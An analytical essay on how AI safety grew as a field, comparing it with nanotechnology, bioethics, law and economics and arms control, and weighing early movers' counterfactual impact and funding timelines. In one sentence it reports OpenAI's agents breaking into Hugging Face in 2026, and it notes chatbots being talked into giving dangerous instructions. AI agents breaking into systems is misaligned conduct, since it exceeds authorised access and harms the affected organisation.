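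Keiper called this reply devastating and thought nobody had found a fatal flaw in the proposal. But researchers who want public money usually have to show that their idea is likely to work, and nobody knew how to build an assembler. Foresight says that by 2005 it saw the lack of a clear path from existing science to its goal as a major obstacle. It published a roadmap with the research organisation Battelle in 2007, seven years after Clinton's announcement and 21 years after *Engines of Creation*.

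Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that scientists also had a motive for rejecting assemblers. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up some research, partly because self-copying machines might run out of control. If such machines were possible, his proposal would be sensible. Bennett and Sarewitz speculate that scientists found giving up research unthinkable and so had to insist that the machines were impossible.

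This probably isn't the full explanation, because scientists were already scorning Drexler's ideas in 1991. Fear of a public backlash may still have reinforced their doubts. McCray writes that advocates of the initiative could easily imagine a reaction like the one against genetically modified food, and Foresight admits that gray goo stopped many scientists from taking Drexler seriously.

Technical doubts are probably the main reason Drexler did not get a large programme, but they explain less well why his approach got no funding at all. The initiative's supporters were happy to promise distant results, and Clinton said some of its goals might take 20 years or more. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, called for basic experiments to explore Drexler's approach, but the initiative had not funded them when The New Atlantis reported on it.

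Muehlhauser suggests that the founders' behaviour also hurt them. They courted the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of chemists, whose help they needed. He sees the same pattern in cryonics, which is freezing dead people in the hope that future medicine will revive them. He is very uncertain whether this behaviour made a difference in either field. The chronology only partly supports him, since Drexler's technical paper came five years before his popular book, though his detailed textbook, *Nanosystems*, came six years after it.

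### Bioethics

American doctors could have kept control of medical ethics if they had wanted to. They had long been the accepted authorities, but from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left individual doctors to interpret its ethical principles. From the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that those principles did not cover, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors saw discussion of these questions as a distraction from practising medicine.

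Philosophers, theologians and other scholars began to study bioethics full time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which opened in 1969. Two years later the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Muehlhauser puts early funding for the field at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, also contributed.

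Government commissions and courts needed advice on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, and the bioethicists had work they could use. Early members of the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human beings. They also wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, whose four principles were respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

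The textbook was available when medical schools started to require the subject. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 schools that responded had a required course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools had one. Doctors had not written competing textbooks, because there had been no market for them. A generation of medical students therefore learnt to discuss ethics in the bioethicists' terms.

Hospitals changed quickly too. In a 1983 survey of more than 400 large hospitals, only 4.3% had ethics committees. A presidential commission encouraged hospitals to create them and published a model bill, and by 1985 the reported share was 60%. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital, so the true rise may have been smaller. In 1988 the main body that accredits American hospitals began to require an ethics committee or an equivalent.

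These figures come from Robert Baker's history *Before Bioethics* (2013), which Muehlhauser quotes at length. Baker argues that the doctors' neglect was decisive, and he compares Europe, where countries faced the same new technologies but medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients, also without involving bioethicists.

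The comparison with Europe is good evidence that new technology alone did not create bioethics. It is weaker evidence that neglect alone did, because Europe differed in other ways. For instance, a national health service can ration treatment without the public argument that the same decision would cause in the United States.

The American founders of bioethics had a more lasting influence on institutions than on opinions. Theologians played an unusually large part in the early field, and its practitioners tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments. Today many bioethicists are openly utilitarian, judging actions by their effects on well-being. The early laws and court decisions still strongly affect medicine, even though many of today's bioethicists would have argued differently.

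### Law and economics

Law and economics studies how legal rules affect people's incentives, for example whether a bankruptcy rule makes banks less willing to lend. The field took shape at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser's account follows *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) by the political scientist Steven Teles. Muehlhauser thought the book might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed, and the few others he consulted on the subject broadly agreed with it.

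Doctors had abandoned medical ethics, but law professors were still working on their own subject. Few of them used economics, though, so newcomers who did could easily find something original to write. Douglas Baird, who later became dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for observing that "a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow".

The law professor Henry Manne did the most to spread the approach. He ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later similar ones for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also raised money for the Olin fellowships, which helped economics students take law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows got academic jobs, mostly in law schools.

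The seminars gave the founders access to people with power. Attendance doesn't show that the judges ruled differently afterwards, though, and judges who already liked economics may have been keener to go. Teles thinks that judges and professors came because the teaching was intellectually stimulating, and that Manne would have achieved less if he had set out mainly to build a network.

In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more started programmes between 1986 and 1989. The Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Like the founders of bioethics, the founders of law and economics achieved a great deal with far less money than is spent on AI safety today.

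The founders of law and economics also had help from people who stood to gain. Some of them belonged to the wider free-market movement, and Muehlhauser thinks support from big business may be the most important reason that movement succeeded. Its policies favoured large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. This explains why money was available, but it explains less about why scholars listened, since many who took up law and economics leaned left or simply wanted legal research to use more evidence.

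Business support could also be a weakness. The first conservative public-interest law firms had close ties to local businessmen, who abandoned their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their own companies. In a 1980 report to the Scaife Foundation, Michael Horowitz advised the movement to depend less on business and compete over ideas in universities. Several foundations changed their strategy, and the next generation of firms won far more important cases.

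### Nuclear arms control

Unlike the first three fields, arms control had to persuade a hostile government. The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, describes how American arms control experts influenced first their own government and then the Soviet Union. These experts included strategists at the RAND Corporation, which had close ties to the US Air Force, and academics at Harvard and MIT. Adler calls them an "epistemic community", the term that Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues use for the people around AI safety.

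Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so generals could not settle arguments by appealing to experience. This gave theorists unusual authority. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if each could survive a first strike and retaliate.

Missile defences looked dangerous from this point of view. If one country builds defences that could stop 100 missiles, and its rival expects to have only 80 left after a surprise attack, the rival can no longer be sure of retaliating. It then has a reason to build more missiles or, in a crisis, to fire first. Arms control therefore differed from disarmament in that its supporters were willing to keep weapons that made a first strike less tempting.

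Members of the arms control community took posts in the Kennedy administration, and one, Jerome Wiesner, became the president's science adviser. Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. At a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument for limiting missile defences. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited these defences.

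The superpowers' decision to agree by treaty to leave most of their own people undefended is easier to understand if their leaders had accepted some of the theory. They might have agreed to such a treaty without the theorists, since missile defences were expensive and did not work well, but both governments could have saved that money without a treaty.

Adler describes the expert "community" as several factions that shared enough common ground to oppose the same rivals. Their influence was reversible. President Reagan revived the idea of a national missile defence in 1983, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

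### The four fields compared

| | Nanotechnology | Bioethics | Law and economics | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a vacuum of authority? | No | Yes in the US, no in Europe | Partly: few lawyers used economics | Yes: nobody had experience of nuclear war between two armed sides |
| Was usable work ready? | Designs, but nothing anyone could build | Yes: reports and a textbook | Yes: methods and seminars | Yes: a theory and treaty proposals |
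| Did a powerful constituency gain? | From the broad version, not Drexler's | Partly: courts and hospitals needed answers | Yes: business and conservative donors | Partly: governments wanted a safer, cheaper arms race |
| How were relations with adjacent scientists? | Hostile | Tense, but doctors did not compete | Mixed at first, then good | Good: scientists were among the founders |
| Who controlled the definition? | Federal science managers | The founders, through texts and teaching | The founders and their academic successors | The founders, until politics changed |

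Founders in the three more successful fields had something powerful people could use immediately. Judges could attend a seminar, a medical school could assign a textbook, and a president could take a proposal to Moscow. Drexler also had a textbook, but a laboratory could not have built an assembler from it, even if it accepted everything in the book.

AI safety specialists found a gap to fill in government but not in universities. In 2023 hardly any British officials knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so Hogarth's taskforce hired people who did. University machine-learning departments already had their own experts and standards, much as chemistry departments did when Drexler appeared. The labs left no gap either, because they own the models and decide who may study them.

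The field's early builders also had some usable work ready. ARC Evals published its proposal for responsible scaling policies about five weeks before the Bletchley summit, and companies were already training models on human feedback. But MIRI's mathematics went largely unused, and the tests for whether a model has crossed a capability threshold have often given ambiguous results. Such tests also become outdated quickly, whereas *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* could serve medical schools for years.

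Powerful groups gain from some parts of AI safety and lose from others. Companies want chatbots that follow instructions, and security agencies want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Few people with money gain from delaying a new model, which may be why the promise to pause weakened as companies and legislatures adopted threshold policies. The conservative law firms' trouble with businessmen suggests that the labs' support is least reliable when safety is expensive. OpenAI's decision to withhold Astra's full cyber capabilities from most customers is some evidence against this.

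The AI safety community's relations with scientists in neighbouring fields began badly, partly because academics distrusted it, but they have improved far more than those in nanotechnology did. Much of the difference is due to the most eminent outsiders. In nanotechnology, a Nobel laureate told Congress that Drexler's main idea was a fantasy, whereas in AI safety, Bengio took up the early movers' main concern and helped make it respectable.

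The early movers in AI safety have weaker control over what "safety" means. The British and American institutes no longer have the word in their names, and many researchers use it to mean ordinary reliability. Drexler lost a lot when others redefined "nanotechnology", but his greater problem was that they also controlled the money. AI safety's early movers have their own money. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety and related work in 2026 are more than twice what Congress gave the nanotechnology initiative in its first year, before adjusting for inflation.

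These comparisons can suggest explanations but can't test them. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, and there are only four cases here. Muehlhauser also preferred fields with helpful published histories, which probably favours the successful ones. A vacuum of authority is also much easier to recognise after someone has filled it. If bioethics had failed, historians might say that doctors had left no room for it.

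American environmentalism, another of Muehlhauser's cases, shows that founders don't always need rich backers. The movement often obstructed big business, and its largest groups relied mainly on individuals and small donors. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans in a Gallup poll who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution rose from 17% to 53%. One of the movement's most useful legal tools, the requirement that federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects, came from a senator's bill in which the main environmental groups had almost no part. Public alarm and luck gave environmentalists much of the help that conservative foundations had given law and economics.

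AI safety also differs from all four fields because some of its founders own part of an institution they are trying to restrain. Anthropic's founders, for example, own part of the company, whereas bioethicists advised hospitals and arms control experts advised presidents. None of these histories shows how long founders with an ownership stake keep their original aims.

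## How much of this would have happened anyway?

Baker could judge what the founders of American bioethics had changed by looking at Europe, where the same medical technologies arrived without those founders. AI safety has no comparison as clean. MIRI, FHI and their donors were at work before any of the later entrants arrived, so estimating their counterfactual value means guessing what those entrants would have done without them.

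### Never, later or differently

Without the early movers, governments, universities and companies might never have taken up catastrophic AI risk, or might have done so a few years later, perhaps after a serious accident. Or they might have started working on AI safety when they did but focused on other problems, such as fraud, bias and chatbots that make things up.

If Oxford had never housed the Future of Humanity Institute, British ministers might have seen no need for an AI Security Institute. They might have waited until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They might also have opened one in 2023, but staffed it from GCHQ and the defence laboratories and had it test only for hacking and biological weapons. The real institute hired Geoffrey Irving and funds alignment research, so the field's early builders clearly influenced it, but this doesn't show which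 of these outcomes Britain would have had without them.

Documented borrowing also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with the framework behind its first scaling policy, so there is little doubt where the idea came from. Without ARC Evals, Anthropic might have thought of something similar a year later, adapted the biosafety levels used in pathogen laboratories on its own, or done nothing.

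The answer probably varies between entrants. Anthropic would probably not exist without the early movers, since several of them co-founded it. But computer science departments could easily have studied the faults of chatbots without any encouragement from MIRI.

### What each answer is worth

In the earlier accounting example, entrants supply 1,900 units of effort and 20% of it, or 380 units, follows the early movers' direction. Suppose 15% of the entrants' effort would have gone the same way unprompted. Then 285 of the 380 units would have happened anyway, and the early movers' net effect is 95 units. If p₀ is the fraction that would have followed anyway and E is the entrants' total effort:

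net effect = (p − p₀) × E

The result depends heavily on p₀, which nobody can observe. If p₀ is 10%, the net effect doubles to 190 units, and if it is 19%, the net effect shrinks to 19. Someone could therefore measure p perfectly and still be wrong about the early movers' effect by a factor of ten. The 95 units also overstate the good done if the same people would otherwise have worked on something useful, because the gain is then only the difference in value between the two kinds of work.

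Early work that only speeds up entry needs a different correction. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of 2030 and entrants contribute a constant 500 units of work a year until then. If early work moves their entry from the start of 2026 to the start of 2024, they contribute 3,500 units instead of 2,500. The early work therefore added 1,000 units, and crediting it with all 3,500 would overstate its effect by a factor of 3.5. If transformative AI arrived later, the entrants' total would be higher, but the gain would still be 1,000.

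The gain from starting early changes if the entrants' effort grows. If their yearly output starts at 100 units and rises by 100 each year as they hire and learn, seven years produce 2,800 units and five produce 1,500. The gain is 1,300 units because an early start adds two years at the end, when the institutions are largest. But if public alarm sets the pace, output depends on the date rather than on how long the entrants have been working. If they would supply 100 units in 2024 and 200 in 2025, missing those two years loses only 300 units.

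The table applies each answer to the case of 500 units a year, keeping the five-point change in direction from the first example.

| Without the early movers, entrants would have | What the early movers added | Units, out of 3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never come | All the entrants' work | 3,500 |
| Come two years later | Two years of work | 1,000 |
| Come on time with other priorities | The 5% that changed direction | 175 |

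The largest figure is twenty times the smallest, even though an observer in 2030 would see the same institutions doing the same work in every row.

### What people say brought them in

Individuals can at least say what influenced them, and Coefficient Giving asked them in 2020 and 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the details. Asya Bergal works on the team that makes the foundation's field-building grants. The 329 respondents to the 2023 survey were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff of AI labs and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

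One open-ended question asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their career path, and answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity" were acceptable. Sixty per cent listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Eleven per cent listed Yudkowsky's writing and 4% listed Bostrom's. 80,000 Hours describes the 60% result as "over 60%" of people in the field, which is slightly imprecise because some respondents had not yet entered it.

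The open-ended question was a good choice, because a list of programmes would have prompted people to tick them. The sample is a bigger problem. Bergal says her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the field-building organisations whose effects it wanted to measure, and that a survey from Coefficient Giving may have made people think of its grantees. Her team tries to correct for this when it uses the data. She also warns that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Those years came before the surge, so the sample can have included few of the academics who now write safety papers without any tie to the dedicated organisations.

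An influence can also be important without being necessary. Bergal asked several people who now work in the field what had made the difference for them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that meeting people at Oxford who took AI safety seriously had sped her up by perhaps six months. Both could truthfully list a student group on the survey form, even though Nanda might otherwise have become a trader and Brewer might have entered the field six months later. Bergal admits that she cherry-picked these accounts.

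Marius Hobbhahn's case shows how several contributors can each claim full credit for the same result. Someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he later took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He says that Apollo Research, the nonprofit he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But he also credits personal grants, encouragement from people in the San Francisco area, and the donors who supplied Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all four, the people behind each can correctly claim that it would not exist without them, and adding up their separate impact reports would count Apollo four times. Hobbhahn had chosen the field years before he joined MATS, so the programme affected what he did in the field rather than his decision to enter it.

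Other alumni describe smaller effects. *MATS alumni impact analysis* includes responses about two new organisations. According to the first, something like the agenda of Timaeus, a research organisation, would probably have appeared anyway, but MATS brought it forward by more than a year. According to the second, Cadenza Labs probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. One programme can therefore have caused some projects and only sped up others, and counting its alumni doesn't distinguish between them.

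### The 2022 BlueDot course

BlueDot Impact tried to make this separation for a single course. In 2022 it received 450 applications for its AI alignment course and offered places to 342 people, 18 of whom were already working on AI safety, according to its *2022 AI alignment course impact*. BlueDot later searched for each person online and sent out a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 were by then working on safety roughly full time. That is 36%, though BlueDot prints 37%.

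The increase was 105 people. BlueDot checked these people's applications and found that 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. It credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot judged that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but rounded this up to all 20 in its conclusion.

The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in all. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who moved into safety work afterwards. If we count only the 20 whose moves the course may have caused, it is about £7,500 each, or nearly £14,000 if "most" means as few as 11. Even £14,000 is a small amount to pay for a career, so the course may have been an excellent investment although it caused only a minority of the moves that followed it.

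This is better evidence than the Coefficient Giving survey because BlueDot could compare people's later careers with plans they had written down beforehand. But BlueDot was still judging its own course. Some of the 85 might have lost interest without the course, which would make 20 too low. On the other hand, BlueDot counts everyone who received an offer, and it admits that in 2022 it had "no idea" who did the readings or attended each session.

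The larger difficulty is that ChatGPT appeared between the applications and the follow-up. A student with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 had many new reasons to be interested by January 2024, with or without a BlueDot course. The 108 people who applied but received no offer went through the same two years, and the more of them who also ended up in AI safety, the less credit the course deserves. BlueDot's analysis doesn't include their outcomes.

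An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. She suggested comparing applicants who had narrowly won a place with those who had narrowly missed one, since the two groups should differ little in ability. Most cohorts are too small for this, so programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the most gifted participants, who are perhaps the most likely to enter the field without a programme.

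When others suggested filling some MATS places by lottery, its director objected that weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time when AGI might be only years away. He also said the programme's main aim was to get people into safety careers quickly, and that it did not need to be the reason they entered. Given that aim, the constant-supply example is the right way to value MATS, and the programme's placement rate greatly overstates what it adds.

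A placement also adds nothing if someone equally good would have taken the job. This is a serious possibility for junior researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 headcount for the whole field. But it argues that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the next, and that some organisations can't fill senior posts at all. Junior researchers may be easy to replace while experienced managers are not, in which case a programme that trains one experienced manager may enlarge the field more than one that trains ten new researchers.

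### Was ChatGPT enough?

In a 2026 forum exchange, a self-described sceptic argued that the AI safety movement might have changed very little. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made the idea of dangerous AI familiar. The sceptic thought that once language models became impressive, popes and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings without help from MIRI.

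ChatGPT reached far more people than any field-building project could. One analyst estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Safety research at the leading machine-learning conferences also grew rapidly afterwards, as the sceptic would expect.

But interest in AI as a whole can't explain the growth in safety papers. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of papers these conferences accepted rose about 2.4-fold, even with NeurIPS missing from the 2026 count, while the number of safety papers rose about 21-fold. The early movers' arguments and money may have drawn researchers to safety in particular. Chatbots may have too, because users could talk them into giving dangerous instructions, which gave researchers new safety problems to publish on.

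The argument from films is weaker. *2001* came out in 1968, and for half a century no government responded by hiring people to test whether computers would disobey their operators. A familiar fear may have made officials easier to persuade, but they still needed someone who could turn that fear into a list of experiments.

80,000 Hours accepts that language models caused some of the field's growth but doesn't think the field would have grown "nearly as much" without field-building. Its evidence is mostly the Coefficient Giving survey and the intuition that field-builders don't have to start from scratch, since many people already worry about AI. But people who are already worried are also more likely to look for work in the field unprompted. 80,000 Hours' claim is more convincing for the dedicated nonprofits, whose technical staff numbers began to climb around 2020, than for the universities,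 where most of the growth came later.

Some defenders of the early movers accept that academics would have worked on something called safety, but doubt that the work would have been useful. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that people with other aims would probably contribute little to its core problems. The commenter guessed that researchers from the effective altruism community had done about 70% of the work by value. If that is right, a 5% change in direction could be worth more than a large increase in undirected effort. But the commenter judged value by the community's own idea of the core problems, so an academic who rejects that idea has no reason to accept the estimate.

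### Interpretability and customers

The sceptic in the 2026 exchange also thought that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway, because "customers don't want a black box". One defender replied by pointing to the field's progress, but others explained that this didn't answer the objection, since interpretability could be a great success even if the early movers had made no difference to it.

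The defender then offered more relevant evidence by comparing a quick count of citations to each company's recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of its safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind led, followed by OpenAI, with everyone else far behind. If customers were driving the research, OpenAI should have led, because it had the most widely used chatbot. The search was crude, and Anthropic's habit of publishing outside the usual archive distorts its figure, but the defender expected a better search to produce the same order.

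Customer demand also explains some kinds of interpretability research better than others. A bank that uses AI to assess loans may need to tell an applicant why it refused one, and researchers were working on such explanations long before the safety community took an interest. The bank has much less use for mechanistic interpretability, which maps the components inside a language model. That work has mostly followed Chris Olah from company to company, and Google DeepMind's cutbacks would be odd if customers were asking for it. Interpretability research would almost certainly have existed without the early movers, but the mechanistic branch might have stayed very small.

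### Christiano and his critics

It is harder to argue that the early movers made a difference with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because one of its inventors agrees that it would have come without them. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his work on the method between 2017 and 2020. Some people in the safety community thought the work had done harm by making chatbots good enough to sell. He answered partly that as RLHF became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop it.

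A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that if other people would have done the work anyway, as this defence held, Christiano had caused no harm but had done no good either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He thought having RLHF early let researchers start on the problems that come after it. It might also have steered companies away from cruder methods that are harder to adjust.

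He conceded that the first of these benefits had been smaller than he hoped. Follow-up ideas such as debate didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, and they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had estimated. Researchers could perhaps have lost little by waiting for others to develop human feedback. In the constant-supply example, this is like gaining two extra years in which the entrants have nothing to work with.

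Another critic doubted that anyone else would have developed the method soon. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own system for learning from human feedback, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his example was poor evidence of what people without that motive would have done.

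Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon provided some outside evidence. An online commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it only on examples of good conversations, without human feedback. The critic who had raised Schulman's motives called the result "economically unviable" and took this as proof that training with human feedback mattered. If the guess was right, it did. But a company whose chatbot is too unruly to sell has every reason to look for a better training method, so the same evidence suggests that the wait for one would have been short.

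By the end of their argument, Christiano guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, and this critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both guesses are for the whole product, and the effect of the training method alone would be smaller.

The same reasoning applies to the early movers' role in starting the labs. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader argued that if field-building is credited with the safety movement, perhaps it should also be blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bergal accepted the principle but doubted that the early movers had sped up AI by much. She thought that without them the world would be facing AI's risks "more blindly".

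Her position holds only if the labs were more likely than the safety movement to have appeared anyway. One reason to believe they were is that anyone who builds a better model can sell it, whereas few people earn money by delaying one, so commercial motives would have replaced a missing AI company sooner than a missing MIRI. The argument is weaker for safety research that is also profitable. The best example is human feedback, where the early movers can claim credit for little more than a head start.

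### Better tests

A researcher could compare topics that early movers promoted with similar ones they ignored. Suppose two topics each had ten papers in 2018, and by 2026 the promoted one has 100 and the ignored one has 60. If both would have grown equally without promotion, promotion accounts for 40 of the promoted topic's 90 extra papers. That assumption is the weak point, because early movers tried to pick topics that would become important. If they were good at it, the promoted topics would have grown faster than the ignored ones anyway, and the comparison would overstate the effect of promotion.

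Existing evidence of this kind mildly favours the sceptics. Reward learning was close to the early movers' concerns, but it seems to have lagged behind robustness and interpretability until companies had a use for it. Agent foundations, which MIRI promoted for years but no company needed, still has hardly any papers at the main conferences.

Comparing countries would also be useful, since the early movers clustered around Oxford, London and the San Francisco Bay. The sceptic in the 2026 exchange noted that Australia's government, in discussing a possible AI safety institute, mostly emphasised deepfake pornography and threats to jobs. That is roughly what we would expect if the mainstream would have arrived on time anyway, but with other priorities. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also fits this pattern, since it sorted systems mainly by their use, although general-purpose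 models were then too new for most officials to have thought about them. Evidence from after the Bletchley summit is much harder to use, because governments without an early community of their own could copy Britain's institute.

Someone could also ask the later entrants who wrote the 804 unlinked safety papers from 2026 what they worked on before, what they would have done next, and where they found their current question. Old grant proposals and emails would be more reliable than memories, just as BlueDot's application forms were. Even honest answers could miss some of the influence. A student who learns about reward hacking in a lecture may never hear of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and would sincerely report that the early movers had nothing to do with her choice.

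## Does mainstreaming weaken the case for investing for long timelines?

A funder choosing between grants has to guess how much governments, companies and universities will do about AI safety. Their future efforts are no easier to observe than what they would have done without the early movers. The guess matters most to people with long timelines, who expect AI to take decades to transform the world.

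### Time to multiply

If transformative AI is twenty years away, money invested now can earn twenty years of returns, and a researcher trained now can train others, who train others. Early investment should therefore achieve more if AI arrives late. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* models the choice philanthropists face between paying for safety research now, in case AGI comes soon, and investing to pay for more of it later. In the model, if AGI is very unlikely to arrive this decade, the best policy is to invest everything and spend nothing on research yet.

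The objection to investing for long timelines is that everyone else's resources grow too. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made an early version of this argument at the Future of Humanity Institute, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He expected more people to work on existential risks in the future, with each extra worker adding less than the one before. Other things being equal, he therefore favored working early, and on risks that might come early. If AI arrives late, many other people will have had time to prepare for it.

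### 2027, 2035 and 2045

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Mia Taylor weigh both sides of whether short timelines offer more leverage. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Leverage here means how much difference a given resource makes in a scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. A planner also needs to consider likelihood. If a grant would do twice as much good in one scenario as in another, but the first is only a third as likely as the second, the second should still get more weight.

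Their three scenarios have AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like the present one, and one of today's leading American labs very likely automates AI research first. The safety community is rich from investments in AI companies but has no time to spend most of its money well. In the 2035 scenario, AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, and other companies or China may have overtaken today's leaders. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. AI probably also improves more gradually after automating its own research, which might leave time to put many roughly human-level AI systems to work on safety.

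MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. The number of people grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and committed money by about 24%, excluding the fortune behind the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At 10% a year, resources would grow 2.4-fold in nine years and sixfold in nineteen, compared with sevenfold and almost seventyfold at 25%. The case for preparing for 2045 therefore depends heavily on the growth rate, and few movements sustain 25% annual growth for two decades. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that this one could fade, lose its money or drift from its values.

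They also give reasons why larger resources might achieve less. With more time, governments and other philanthropists are more likely to notice the risk of an AI takeover and spend money to reduce it. They might deal with it well enough on their own that the early movers' extra money would add little. The early movers would probably also have less influence over AI projects. Many now work at or with the leading labs, but they would find it harder to reach the people running a government project or a Chinese company.

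Some of this outside attention has come sooner than MacAskill and Taylor assumed. They wrote their note in January 2026, before the White House accord and before Britain's prime minister created a cabinet committee on AI. Short timelines are still more neglected than long ones are likely to be, but the gap has probably narrowed.

### Putting a value on each date

People can reduce the chance that AI takes over, or improve the future if it doesn't. MacAskill and Taylor value the first by multiplying the reduction in risk by the value of a future without a takeover. They value the second by multiplying the improvement by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

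To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them together. A score of 1 would mean that avoiding a takeover guaranteed a future close to the best possible. The table lists Taylor's guess first and MacAskill's second, and each row assumes success in the rows above it.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
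| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures in moral reflection or in compromise between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
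| Published score | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

MacAskill's scores are much lower, mainly because he thinks few people have values that would lead to a near-best future, but he and Taylor both rank 2035 first. They score 2027 lower because a sudden leap in AI would make it easier for a tiny group to seize power, and 2045 lower because China would be more likely to lead. Each assumes that Chinese dominance would carry about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. Taylor seems to have made a small arithmetic error, since her percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change her ranking.

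Dividing the 2035 score by the 2027 score gives a break-even ratio of 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. She would have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.54 on MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would clear this bar, so they advise these people to focus on short timelines. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and it is hard to see how new projects could absorb tens of billions of dollars in time. If it arrives later, funders could build organisations gradually and perhaps eventually pay for AI researchers,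 who would be much easier to hire in large numbers than human researchers.

Neither ratio includes the effect of mainstreaming on how much risk is left to reduce, which MacAskill and Taylor discuss but don't quantify. If later entrants would have achieved half of the researcher's one-point cut in 2035 without her, her own contribution is half a point. To match that in 2027, she would need a cut of about 0.65 points on Taylor's numbers or 0.77 on MacAskill's. Fairly ordinary crowding could therefore cancel the advantage of the later date.

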